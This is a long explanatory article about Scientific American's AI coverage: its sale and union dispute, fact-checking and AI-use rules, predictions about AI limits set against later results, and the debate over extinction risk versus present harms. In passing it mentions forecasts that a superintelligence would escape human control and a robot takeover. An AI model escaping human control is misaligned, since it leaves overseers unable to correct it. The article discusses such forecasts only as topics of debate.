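# Scientific American on artificial intelligence: its coverage of AI risk, AI capabilities and the debate between them

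## The magazine and who speaks in it about AI

*Scientific American* is a US popular-science magazine that first appeared in 1845. In its best-known articles, scientists explain their own research to general readers. More than 150 Nobel laureates have written for it, according to *SciAm is on the move* (2026), the first letter to readers from its current editor in chief, Jeanna Bryner. Bryner also acknowledges that past editors advocated granting patents only to white Americans and gave eugenicists a platform.

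Artificial intelligence is now one of the magazine's regular subjects, and the people who write about it there disagree about what AI can do, whether the risk of human extinction or the harm AI already does deserves attention, and whether people can control advanced AI. A quotation from *Scientific American* on one of these questions may come from its editors, a reporter, or an outside author with whom the editors disagree.

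A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Writers who think the existential risk from AI is overblown tend to point to present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination, deepfakes and wrong medical advice. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people intend.

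### Ownership, sale and staff

The academic publisher Springer Nature, which also publishes *Nature*, owned the magazine for years. On 23 June 2026 it announced that it was selling the magazine to LabX Media Group, a Canadian company that already owned *Discover* and *The Scientist*. Fifteen staff lost their jobs. Bryner, until then the executive editor, succeeded David Ewalt, who had been editor in chief for about a year.

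The sale came three days before officials were due to count the votes in a union election. In April about 40 employees had asked Springer Nature to recognise their union, and Writers Guild of America East's *Scientific American Unionizes with WGA East, Demands Voluntary Recognition* (2026) lists editorial independence among their concerns, along with pay and workload. The staff called the sale "blatant union-busting" in Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE-Scientific American Union Statement on Springer Nature's Sale and Layoffs* (2026). By their figures, the 15 people laid off included nearly a third of those the union would represent and 60 percent of its organising committee. They also said they had "reason to believe" that Springer Nature sold because it feared reprisals from the Trump administration over the magazine's reporting, and that the company had repeatedly tried to quash or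 soften political stories.

Springer Nature said in its press release, *Springer Nature to divest its consumer media businesses* (2026), that it was selling *Scientific American* and its German sister magazine to focus on publishing for research, health and education. The two magazines together brought in about €25 million in 2025, and the company expected to make slightly more operating profit in 2027 without them, which suggests they were losing a little money. LabX Media Group (2026) described the purchase as a way to reach more scientific readers and said the magazine would remain a distinct brand. Neither release mentions the layoffs or the union.

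Ewalt's own words support the charge of political fear. *The Fall of "Scientific American"* (Fraizer, 2026), an investigation for *The Nation*, quotes a recording of a March 2026 staff meeting in which he confirmed that editors had been under instructions the previous summer to keep the word "Trump" out of headlines, because Springer Nature's executives kept looking at the site. "They are so fucking afraid of the Trump administration," he said. The company had reason to worry. In June 2025 *Axios* reported that the government had cancelled all its subscriptions to Springer Nature publications, which put as much as $25 million in contracts at risk, though officials later reversed most of the cuts. Publicly, however, a Springer Nature spokesperson told Gizmodo, for *Trump Reportedly Cuts Funding for Publisher of Prestigious Nature Journals*, that there was "no material change to our customers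 or their spend". The fear was probably real in 2025, but it may not have caused the sale a year later, since a company may also drop a small, unprofitable sideline for the reason it gives.

The union won its election 31 to 1. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections, counted the votes on 26 June and certified the union on 8 July, according to the NLRB's *Scientific American, a wholly owned subsidiary of Springer Nature* (2026). The employer asked for a review, and that case is still open. Two weeks after the sale, the magazine's company petitioned for another election. The union won that one too, and the NLRB issued a second certification on 30 October, according to its *Scientific American, Inc.* (2026).

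### Kinds of article, and how the magazine checks them

Scientific American publishes five kinds of text about AI, and they carry very different authority. Editorials, such as "Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone", state the editors' collective view. The editor in chief writes the monthly letter at the front of the magazine as an individual. Outside authors write guest opinion articles, which are printed with a note that the views are not necessarily the magazine's. In reporting by staff and freelancers, the views are mostly those of the people quoted. The website also reprints pieces from The Conversation, a nonprofit outlet where academics write for the public.

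Scientific American uses a note on guest articles to disclaim their opinions, but it is still responsible for their facts, or at least it took that position when it ran a network of bloggers under a similar note. In an older post, *A Response to Recent Criticism*, an editor wrote that the bloggers carried the magazine's imprimatur and that the magazine had a responsibility to hold their work to its standards of accuracy.

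Scientific American publishes those standards. Its *Standards and Ethics* (version of 8 April 2026) requires fact-checking for all "original and translated" articles. For most of them, a checker confirms names, affiliations, definitions, broad statistics and "basic study findings". Features by journalists get a longer check, in which the checker also contacts the people interviewed. Urgent online stories may be published first and checked afterward. The policy does not mention reprints. It also does not extend the longer check to opinion articles or to features by scientists, although readers probably trust scientists' features most.

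This sort of check will catch a wrong number but can do little about a forecast. If an author argues that LLMs will never truly reason, or that a superintelligence would escape human control, a checker can confirm the studies the author cites but not the conclusion.

Fact-checking cannot settle every dispute, even about AI's present harms. In an article for the March 2026 issue, which carried a special report on life with AI, Hilke Schellmann wrote that some algorithms used in patient care had turned out to be racist. A reader, Wendy Rosenblum, looked up one of the studies behind this, a 2019 paper showing that a common algorithm rated Black patients as lower-risk than equally sick white patients because it used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. The study called this "racially biased", and Rosenblum thought the difference mattered because "racist" implies conscious belief.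 Schellmann replied that algorithms have no intent but can still produce racist outcomes. Both accepted the study's finding and disagreed only about how to describe it.

The standards also rule out "equal time" for views "not backed by overwhelming scientific consensus". This is easy to apply to vaccines or evolution, where one side has the consensus, but on AI risk neither side does. Read literally, the rule would deny equal time both to researchers who fear extinction and to those who dismiss the idea, which the editors can hardly have meant. More likely, it applies only where a consensus exists. If so, it gives no guidance on existential risk, and the editors have to use their own judgement about whom to print.

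An editor's habit of asking for consensus may still tilt the coverage a little toward present harms. Researchers can measure what a hospital algorithm did to patients last year and repeat the measurement until most of them agree, but they can't do that with human extinction. The editor will therefore find more consensus behind articles on present harms. That is a fair reason to trust those articles more as reports of fact, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

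### The cutback in opinion articles

Guest opinion articles let outside authors argue about AI at length and disagree with one another. In 2025 the space for these articles shrank sharply, for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Scientific American and the Collapse of Science Journalism* (Horgan, 2026) contains the fullest insider's account, from Dan Vergano, a senior editor and one of the 15 who lost their jobs. The magazine hired him in 2023 to help edit opinion columns. Vergano said that after Donald Trump's re-election, scientists were too afraid of losing their funding to criticise the government in print, so management directed him to start writing columns himself. In May 2025 he wrote "Science Tells Us the U.S. Is Heading toward a Dictatorship". Shortly afterwards management ended staff-written opinion columns and "greatly ratcheted down" those by outsiders.

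Both men have a history with the magazine. Vergano had just been through the layoffs, and John Horgan, a science writer, lost a staff job there in 1997 before returning to write more than 500 online columns. But Fraizer reports much the same sequence of events. The opinion department was publishing about 15 pieces a month in early 2025. After the May column, management told it to "pause" until a new editor in chief arrived. By March 2026 the section seemed to be gone for good and its editors had other jobs. Scientific American's *Masthead*, in a version from Ewalt's time, lists no opinion editor. The main difference is that Vergano described a steep reduction in outside pieces, while Fraizer described something closer to a closure.

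Ewalt defended the result at the March meeting. He denied "kowtowing" to the administration and said he had never told anyone not to go after it. When he asked who had ever heard him say not to cover a political story, two people raised their hands. He said he just did not want to hear his staff's opinions, which he did not consider their "strongest weapon". He thought hard-hitting, objective reporting would also keep them out of trouble with Springer Nature. Plenty of editors prefer reporting to commentary, and Fraizer accepts that the choice had legitimate journalistic reasons. But Ewalt's preference cannot explain how the pause began, because management ordered it before he started.

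Neither account contains any suggestion that the company interfered with articles about AI, but the AI debate lost a venue. Most of the magazine's guest opinion articles on AI must therefore date from before the summer of 2025, and their authors have had little chance to defend or revise them there as AI has advanced. Since then, outside experts have mostly reached its readers through quotations that a reporter selected, reprints, or features on their own research. Bryner has promised to keep publishing scientists' accounts of their own work, but she did not mention opinion articles in her first letter. Vergano told Horgan after the sale that the magazine was still covering science policy, which he called a good thing.

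### The magazine's own use of AI

The standards page also limits the staff's own use of AI. According to the April 2026 version, people make the magazine's articles, artwork, videos and podcasts. Staff may use AI for research, idea generation, transcription, production, brief summaries, translation into English and automated audio. They may not publish AI-generated text or images without a clear editorial reason, such as an article about generative AI, and they must label any they do publish. Freelancers may not submit AI-generated pitches or drafts, and the magazine can retract the work of anyone who does.

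A few weeks before that version appeared, Ewalt opened his letter for the March issue, Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026), by confessing that an AI had written it. He had talked through his points aloud, and the program had transcribed and organized them. "It provided the form; I provided the soul," the letter reads. His main argument was that if he had explained his ideas to an intern and asked for a draft, some people might have called him lazy, but nobody would have been so offended. He also said he would be "livid" if a reporter filed a story written wholly by a bot.

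He also maintained that the AI had created no new ideas, which does not fit his own account. After the first draft, the program suggested adding a figure on the growth of AI in research. He agreed, and it inserted the letter's only statistics, a finding by the publisher Wiley that the share of researchers using AI had risen from 57 to 84 percent in a year.

Scientific American's *Readers respond to the March 2026 issue* (2026) includes several replies from readers who found mistakes in that same paragraph. Karl Stephan pointed out that AI tools could not be impressive for "improving at a logarithmic pace", because logarithmic growth starts fast and then slows down. The usual word is "exponential", which describes growth that starts slowly and then speeds up. The slip is awkward because the magazine's contributors argue about how far AI will go. Alexander Traplin noted that Wiley's "major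 2025 study" was a report with no named author and had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Ewalt answered that the entire magazine is fact-checked, but that he had deliberately run this text as the machine produced it because the point was to consider what AI could do. The letter meets the April rules on labelling, and an experiment with AI is a plausible editorial reason. It does not meet the rules on fact-checking, and it contained no warning to readers in March that its text was unchecked.

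The other correspondents mostly took up his question about who the author was. Martin Brilliant thought it was Ewalt, and compared the AI to Maxwell Perkins, the editor who drastically reshaped Thomas Wolfe's novels. John Petri thought that dictating a list of thoughts was only preparation for writing. Evelin Sullivan asked whether Ewalt would ever have learned to organise his thinking if he had had such a tool when young. Marco Hahn, a former programmer, was willing to call the text Ewalt's own if Ewalt had "checked everything thoroughly", which Ewalt had chosen not to do.

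There is no sign so far that the rules have changed under LabX. In July Vergano still sent Horgan a link to the spring version as the magazine's policy. One clause is out of date, because it commits the magazine to the AI policies of "our parent company, Springer Nature". LabX is more permissive at *Lab Manager*, a trade magazine it also owns, where staff may publish AI-generated text once they have edited and fact-checked it, with the disclaimer given in Lab Manager's *AI Use Policy*.

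## What its writers said AI could not do, and what happened

Some of the claims about AI's limits in *Scientific American* are now old enough to check. The writers often combine three different claims. The first is that AI fails at a named task, which anyone can check by giving the task to a newer model. The second is that AI is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can check this by counting failures, but they may still disagree about whether the failure rate is low enough. The third is that AI does not understand what it is doing. No result can settle this unless the critic says beforehand what a machine would have to do to change their mind.

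In practice, critics use failures at named tasks as evidence that understanding is missing. The trouble starts when newer models stop failing.

### The pronoun test

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then director of Uber AI Labs, wrote *Am I Human?* for the magazine's March 2017 issue. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because a program can pass it by dodging questions. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa fooled about a third of its judges. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4."

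One of the replacements Marcus described was the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. His example was "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People see at once that "it" is the table, because they know Styrofoam is weak. If the last word were "steel", "it" would be the ball. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get only one of the two versions right, so it will score 50 percent.

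Marcus wrote that tying language to knowledge of materials in this way "remains far out of reach for machines". In a sidebar, also included in the online version, *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist John Pavlus reported that the winner of a 2016 contest scored 58 percent, short of the 90 percent needed to pass.

Models reached that mark in November 2019, less than three years after the article. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores on a standard set of 273 questions rose from 72.5 percent in May 2019 to 90.1 percent that November. Marcus and two of the test's developers helped write the paper, which concludes that solving the puzzles "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning".

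This looks partly like moving the goalposts, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for the puzzles without addressing the problem of understanding. The position is also coherent, since anyone with common sense will pass the test but a program might pass without it.

But if passing a test doesn't count as evidence of understanding, critics have to name something that would. Since 2014, Marcus has asked for a program that can watch any film or television show and explain why the characters act as they do. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview soon after the 2024 Nobel Prizes, he told Hoffmann that he thought AI still couldn't do this, and that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could do it with new films.

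### Marcus in 2022, and Scott Alexander's objection

In May 2022 Google's AI company DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could do many different tasks. One of the company's executives declared that in the search for AGI "the game is over". Marcus responded in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, which the magazine published online that June.

Most of his evidence came from failures at specific tasks. Gato generated three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher who had just thrown a ball. One was right, and the other two included players who were not in the picture. When asked for a horse riding an astronaut, Google's image generator Imagen drew astronauts riding horses. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic and wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation.

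He also described a Tesla on autopilot that drove toward a worker carrying a stop sign until the human driver intervened. The car could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but it didn't slow down for a person carrying a stop sign. This supports his broader complaint about unfamiliar situations better than any of the captions do.

Marcus blamed deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies all these systems. He argued that the patterns it learns are "superficial not conceptual", and that its results are hard to interpret and hard to combine with other processes such as memory and reasoning.

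The blogger Scott Alexander raised an objection at about the same time. Marcus's reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, summarises it as a repeating pattern. A company releases a model, and Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails and concludes that it lacks true intelligence. Then a bigger model of the same sort does those tasks, and Marcus finds slightly harder ones. Alexander had found that a newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered four of six questions that the original got wrong.

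Marcus granted that the new version was probably more likely to answer any one question correctly. But he thought bigger models had merely been trained on more examples of how people string words together, and still had no model of the world behind the words. He also pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the old version failed, so the test couldn't have shown whether the new one had become worse at others. And because companies keep their training data secret, Alexander couldn't rule out that someone had added Marcus's published examples to it. Marcus offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and his collaborator Ernest Davis would still find plenty of failures.

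Alexander declined the bet because he agreed that they would, but he disputed what the failures prove. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. For the human brain he offered 100 trillion, a figure he himself called irresponsible. GPT-3 reasoned badly but better than GPT-2, so he argued that its mistakes were weak evidence of what a brain-sized network could do. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent against GPT-3's 63. He argued that five-year-olds reason worse than adults without missing a part of the brain. He was "close to 50-50" on whether a large enough network would develop a model of the world by itself.

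Alexander had the better of this argument. Marcus was right about GPT-3's arithmetic, but within three years mathematicians were struggling to find calculations that OpenAI's newer o4-mini could not do. Size alone did not produce the improvement, since o4-mini was lighter than earlier models and had extra training on specialised data with human feedback. Marcus may therefore have been right that making 2022-style models bigger would not have been enough.

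### Looking inside the models

Alexander and Marcus both judged the models by their answers. In 2023 the magazine published George Musser's feature *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, about researchers who had looked inside the models.

Kenneth Li of Harvard and his colleagues trained a small version of GPT on millions of Othello games, given as plain lists of moves. They then used a second, tiny network, called a probe, to examine the first network's internal activity and found a representation of the board. To test whether the network used that representation, they altered it, for instance by turning a black piece white, and the network adjusted its moves accordingly.

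The alteration matters because a probe can find patterns that a network never uses. Here, changing the pattern changed the play, which counts directly against the idea that networks trained on text can learn only superficial patterns. Belinda Li and her colleagues at MIT found something similar in networks that played a text adventure. After reading "You take the key", the networks updated an internal record of who had the key.

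Musser's evidence doesn't show how far this goes in a large chatbot, and a board game is much simpler than the world. Musser also wrote that slightly rewording a problem could leave LLMs unable to solve it. He agreed with Marcus that the results are hard to interpret, writing that even the inventors of these systems were baffled by some of their abilities.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, took a much harder line that year in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion article mainly about present harms. They wrote that LLMs "have no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. The magazine reprinted the article in its February 2024 issue.

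They also attacked OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve new problems that were not in its training data. "No one can test these claims", they wrote, because OpenAI would not release or even describe the data. This was a fair complaint about GPT-4, since outsiders who can't see a model's training data can't easily tell whether it has solved a problem or reproduced an answer from that data. But they can still test a model on problems whose answers nobody has published or, better still, that nobody has solved.

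### Mathematics as the test

In June 2025, Lyndie Chiou reported in *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* that OpenAI had commissioned Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to produce 300 mathematics questions with unpublished solutions. Earlier models solved less than 2 percent of them. By April 2025, o4-mini was solving around 20 percent of a set that ran from undergraduate to research level.

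Epoch then brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley to write harder questions, with a $7,500 reward for each one that o4-mini couldn't solve. They had agreed to discuss the questions only on the messaging app Signal, in case an LLM scanned their email and learned from it. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia gave the model what he described as an open question in number theory, suitable for a PhD student, which it answered correctly in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found only 10 questions that the model couldn't solve.

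Ono, a paid consultant to Epoch, told Chiou that such models were "already outperforming most of our best graduate students in the world". That claim went too far for the time. Two months later Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins, published an opinion article, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. She reported that o4-mini and four other available models had failed to produce a single fully correct solution to that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The two results are compatible because Ono's question had a numerical answer, while the Olympiad requires a proof.

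Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done much better, solving five of the six problems. Riehl still wasn't worried. The models often generate several solutions and submit the best, which the students can't do, and the Olympiad's president said the organization could not validate the companies' methods. Olympiad problems are also very different from research, where a single question can take nine years. In her own field, every chatbot she asked made the same subtle mistake about infinite-dimensional categories.

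Riehl said she would welcome, as evidence, AI proofs that a proof assistant had verified, but "we aren't quite there, yet". A proof assistant is an ordinary program, with no AI in it, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

That was true for about a year. Early in 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a trial of AI on research problems, and the models solved a few. One mathematician told Scientific American that colleagues were "in shock", while Kevin Barreto, a student who had used AI to solve an open problem, was "somewhat disappointed". By March, publicly available models were proving minor theorems that working mathematicians could use, Joseph Howlett reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

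On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. This was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof. The company had it checked in Lean, a proof assistant. Scientific American's news report, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, said this check all but guaranteed that the proof was correct.

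The agents' method, called forcing, came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A third, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied this. The magazine explained in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that forcing relies on a term for an outside force. The official problem includes this term, but most experts leave it out, so some might call the solution a loophole. Buckmaster and Alpöge closed the loophole on 20 November with an AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

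On the same day, Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The magazine's report said, "There is no superlative strong enough for how this would transform mathematics," as quoted in Lee's *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Its headline was sensibly hedged with "claims to prove". The next day, 21 November, the community that maintains Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

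The models cannot have copied these proofs from their training data, because the proofs did not yet exist. A model can still borrow methods, as the Navier-Stokes case shows, but so can a mathematician. Bender and Hanna's claim that LLMs can't reason is wrong about the models of 2026 if reasoning means reaching a new conclusion from premises by valid steps. If they meant that reasoning requires understanding, the proofs are not evidence for or against their claim.

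The argument has since moved to whether people understand the results. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI "proofs" have not. They have a point about some of the proofs, since Buckmaster could barely read the explanation that the LLMs wrote for his own result on a simpler set of equations. But a proof that nobody understands yet may only need more time. By October, human experts had already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

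### Cars, radiologists, agents and the date of AGI

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check the answer. Marcus's 2022 article was more about products for the everyday world. He wrote that companies had publicised but "never delivered" driverless cars, automated radiologists and all-purpose digital agents. He expected a "winter of deflated expectations", and thought investment would dry up if AI stayed unreliable.

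Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), and the company's own analysis of over 270 million miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. This is the same sort of failure as the Tesla and the stop sign. Marcus was right that unusual situations would keep causing trouble, but he was wrong to think this would keep the cars off the market.

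AI assists radiologists but has not replaced them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) found that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it.

Digital agents are harder to score. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is a large improvement, but the agent still fell short on more than half the projects, so it is not yet all-purpose.

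The investment winter has not come. Marcus himself complained to Hoffmann that venture capitalists wanted to fund only LLMs. He set no date for the winter, so his warning can't be called wrong, but a reader who acted on it in 2022 would have missed the boom.

In a June 2022 excerpt from *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Gary Marcus wrote that "we are still light-years away" from human-level AI. The magazine's later text reads "likely decades away". The revision is an improvement because a light-year is a distance, so nobody can check a forecast against it. "Decades" means at least two, so the revised forecast was that human-level AI would likely arrive in 2042 or later.

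Forecasters still disagree about that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 and 2047 for AI that outdoes top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century. Those dates would support Marcus's view, but the definition is demanding, and the panel answered in April and May, before the big proofs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used to expect a longer wait, now thinks AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he gives the progress in mathematics as a major reason. His view is closer to that of Tamlyn Hunt, another of the magazine's outside authors, who forecast very fast progress.

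The table shows how the main claims stood in December 2026.

| Claim | Date | Author | Kind of article | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what "it" refers to is "far out of reach for machines" | March 2017 | Marcus | Feature by an outside scientist | Overtaken in November 2019 |
| GPT-3 struggles with basic arithmetic | June 2022 | Marcus | Outside author's argument | Right about GPT-3; overtaken by later models |
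| Deep learning finds only superficial patterns | June 2022 | Marcus | Outside author's argument | Still open for chatbots; the Othello experiment counts against it |
| AI copes badly with unusual situations | June 2022 | Marcus | Outside author's argument | Partly right: the failures continue, but useful products exist |
| Companies never delivered driverless cars | June 2022 | Marcus | Outside author's argument | Overtaken |
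| Companies never delivered automated radiologists or all-purpose agents | June 2022 | Marcus | Outside author's argument | Partly right |
| Investment will dry up if AI stays unreliable | June 2022 | Marcus | Outside author's argument | Still open, with no sign of it so far |
| Human-level AI is "likely decades away" | 2022 | Marcus | Outside author's argument | Still open |
| LLMs can't reason | 2023 | Bender and Hanna | Guest opinion article | Overtaken, on the ordinary meaning of "reason" |
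| LLMs don't understand | 2023 | Bender and Hanna | Guest opinion article | Still open |
| Nobody can test whether GPT-4 solves new problems | 2023 | Bender and Hanna | Guest opinion article | Partly right: outsiders couldn't check its data, but unsolved problems offer another test |
| Language models build internal models of the world | 2023 | Musser | Reported feature | Right for the small networks in the experiments; still open how far it extends |
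| AI outperforms most of the best mathematics graduate students | June 2025 | Ono, quoted by Chiou | News report | Partly right: too strong in 2025, more plausible since |
| AI can't yet supply formally checked proofs that mathematicians can rely on | August 2025 | Riehl | Guest opinion article | Overtaken in September 2026 |

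## Extinction risk or present harm: which deserves attention

Scientific American's *Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone* (2023) is the editors' own statement on the dangers of AI, and nearly all of it is about present harms. The magazine's newsletter of 5 September 2023 introduced it as an editorial.

The editors named five kinds of problem. Companies train AI on the work of artists, writers and programmers without paying or crediting them (copyright). Even developers don't quite know how their products reach decisions, so a patient can ask a doctor, but not an AI, to explain a wrong diagnosis (safety). Someone whose loan or job application fails an automated screening can't appeal to the program (fairness). Companies test their products in controlled conditions that leave out much of the real world (efficacy). It is also unclear who owns the information users type in, and who is responsible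 when ChatGPT makes up an answer or someone uses an image generator for libel (ethics).

The editors thought no single agency could regulate chatbots, drug-discovery programs and self-driving cars, because they go wrong in different ways. They wanted US agencies to agree quickly on common rules and then add specific ones for the industries they oversee.

Scientific American's editors came closest to discussing extinction risk in one short paragraph about people who were alarmed by AI. They wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern machine learning, "is also scared about how AI has grown", but did not say what scared him. They presented a proposed moratorium on more powerful systems as time to sort out "all these issues", meaning the ones they had listed, and compared it to biologists' pause in the 1970s on moving DNA between organisms. They neither endorsed nor dismissed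 the moratorium. They did not use the word "extinction", although the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had released a one-sentence statement in May that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

*Nature*, which then had the same owner as *Scientific American*, did take a side that summer. In an editorial, its editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Anyone who remembers *Scientific American*'s editors dismissing extinction risk may be thinking of *Nature* or of a guest article.

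### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

The guest article most likely to cause that confusion is a 2023 piece by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who also denied that LLMs can reason. In print it had the blunter title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They argued that present harms are real and that talk of extinction rests on bad science, serves AI companies and diverts regulators.

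Their list of present harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also describe contractors who do traumatic, badly paid work labelling data to keep chatbots from producing the worst material, and employers who lay people off and rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output. People who fear extinction can accept that these harms are real, so the argument depends on the other three premises.

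They used the term "junk science" for a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and for OpenAI's own reports on that model. But the case for extinction risk is older than this work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a version of it by 2003, and the computer scientist Eliezer Yudkowsky had done so by 2008. If GPT-4 had turned out to be useless, that would have been a reason to expect the danger later, but it would not have weakened these arguments.

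Bender and Hanna developed the third premise in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Horgan (2026) reports in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* that they regard doom scenarios as an especially clever type of hype, because a machine that might kill everyone must be very powerful, and its makers can pose as "heroes out to save humanity". Horgan agrees, and compares AI executives to mobsters running a protection racket. Companies may well benefit from these warnings, but the warnings can still be true. Some of the people who give them are not selling AI, including Yoshua Bengio, a university professor who signed the extinction statement. Companies also talk about immediate harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites corporate communications that show strong concern about such harms, at least those that affect a company's brand.

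Bender and Hanna argued that regulators were being taken in by talk of extinction. They cited the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to curtail "the most significant sources of AI risks". They read that phrase as a hint at the apocalypse, though it could just as easily cover fraud or bias. According to the editors, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating ChatGPT's inaccuracies at about the same time, so at least one regulator was still working on a present harm.

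### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a version of the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which cites Bender and Hanna's article as a source for it. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

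Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall, and in the first study the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points.

In one contrary result, from the second study, the existential headlines lowered people's rating of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the P value was 0.051, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study measured the same effect with 4,800 new participants and found no significant change.

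This is good evidence about members of the public who have just read five headlines, but Bender and Hanna's claim was mainly about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Settling that would require comparing what officials worked on before and after the extinction warnings. It would also require separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers as a simpler explanation for the surge of interest and investment in AI.

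Extinction stories may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, even a campaigner who cares only about extinction might do better to talk about present harms.

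### Whether the extinction risk is imaginary

Bender and Hanna called extinction risk a "fantasy", and if they were right, it would deserve no attention. The magazine had published the opposing case eight years earlier, in October 2015, when its columnist David Pogue wrote about Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Pogue published parts of their conversation online as *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

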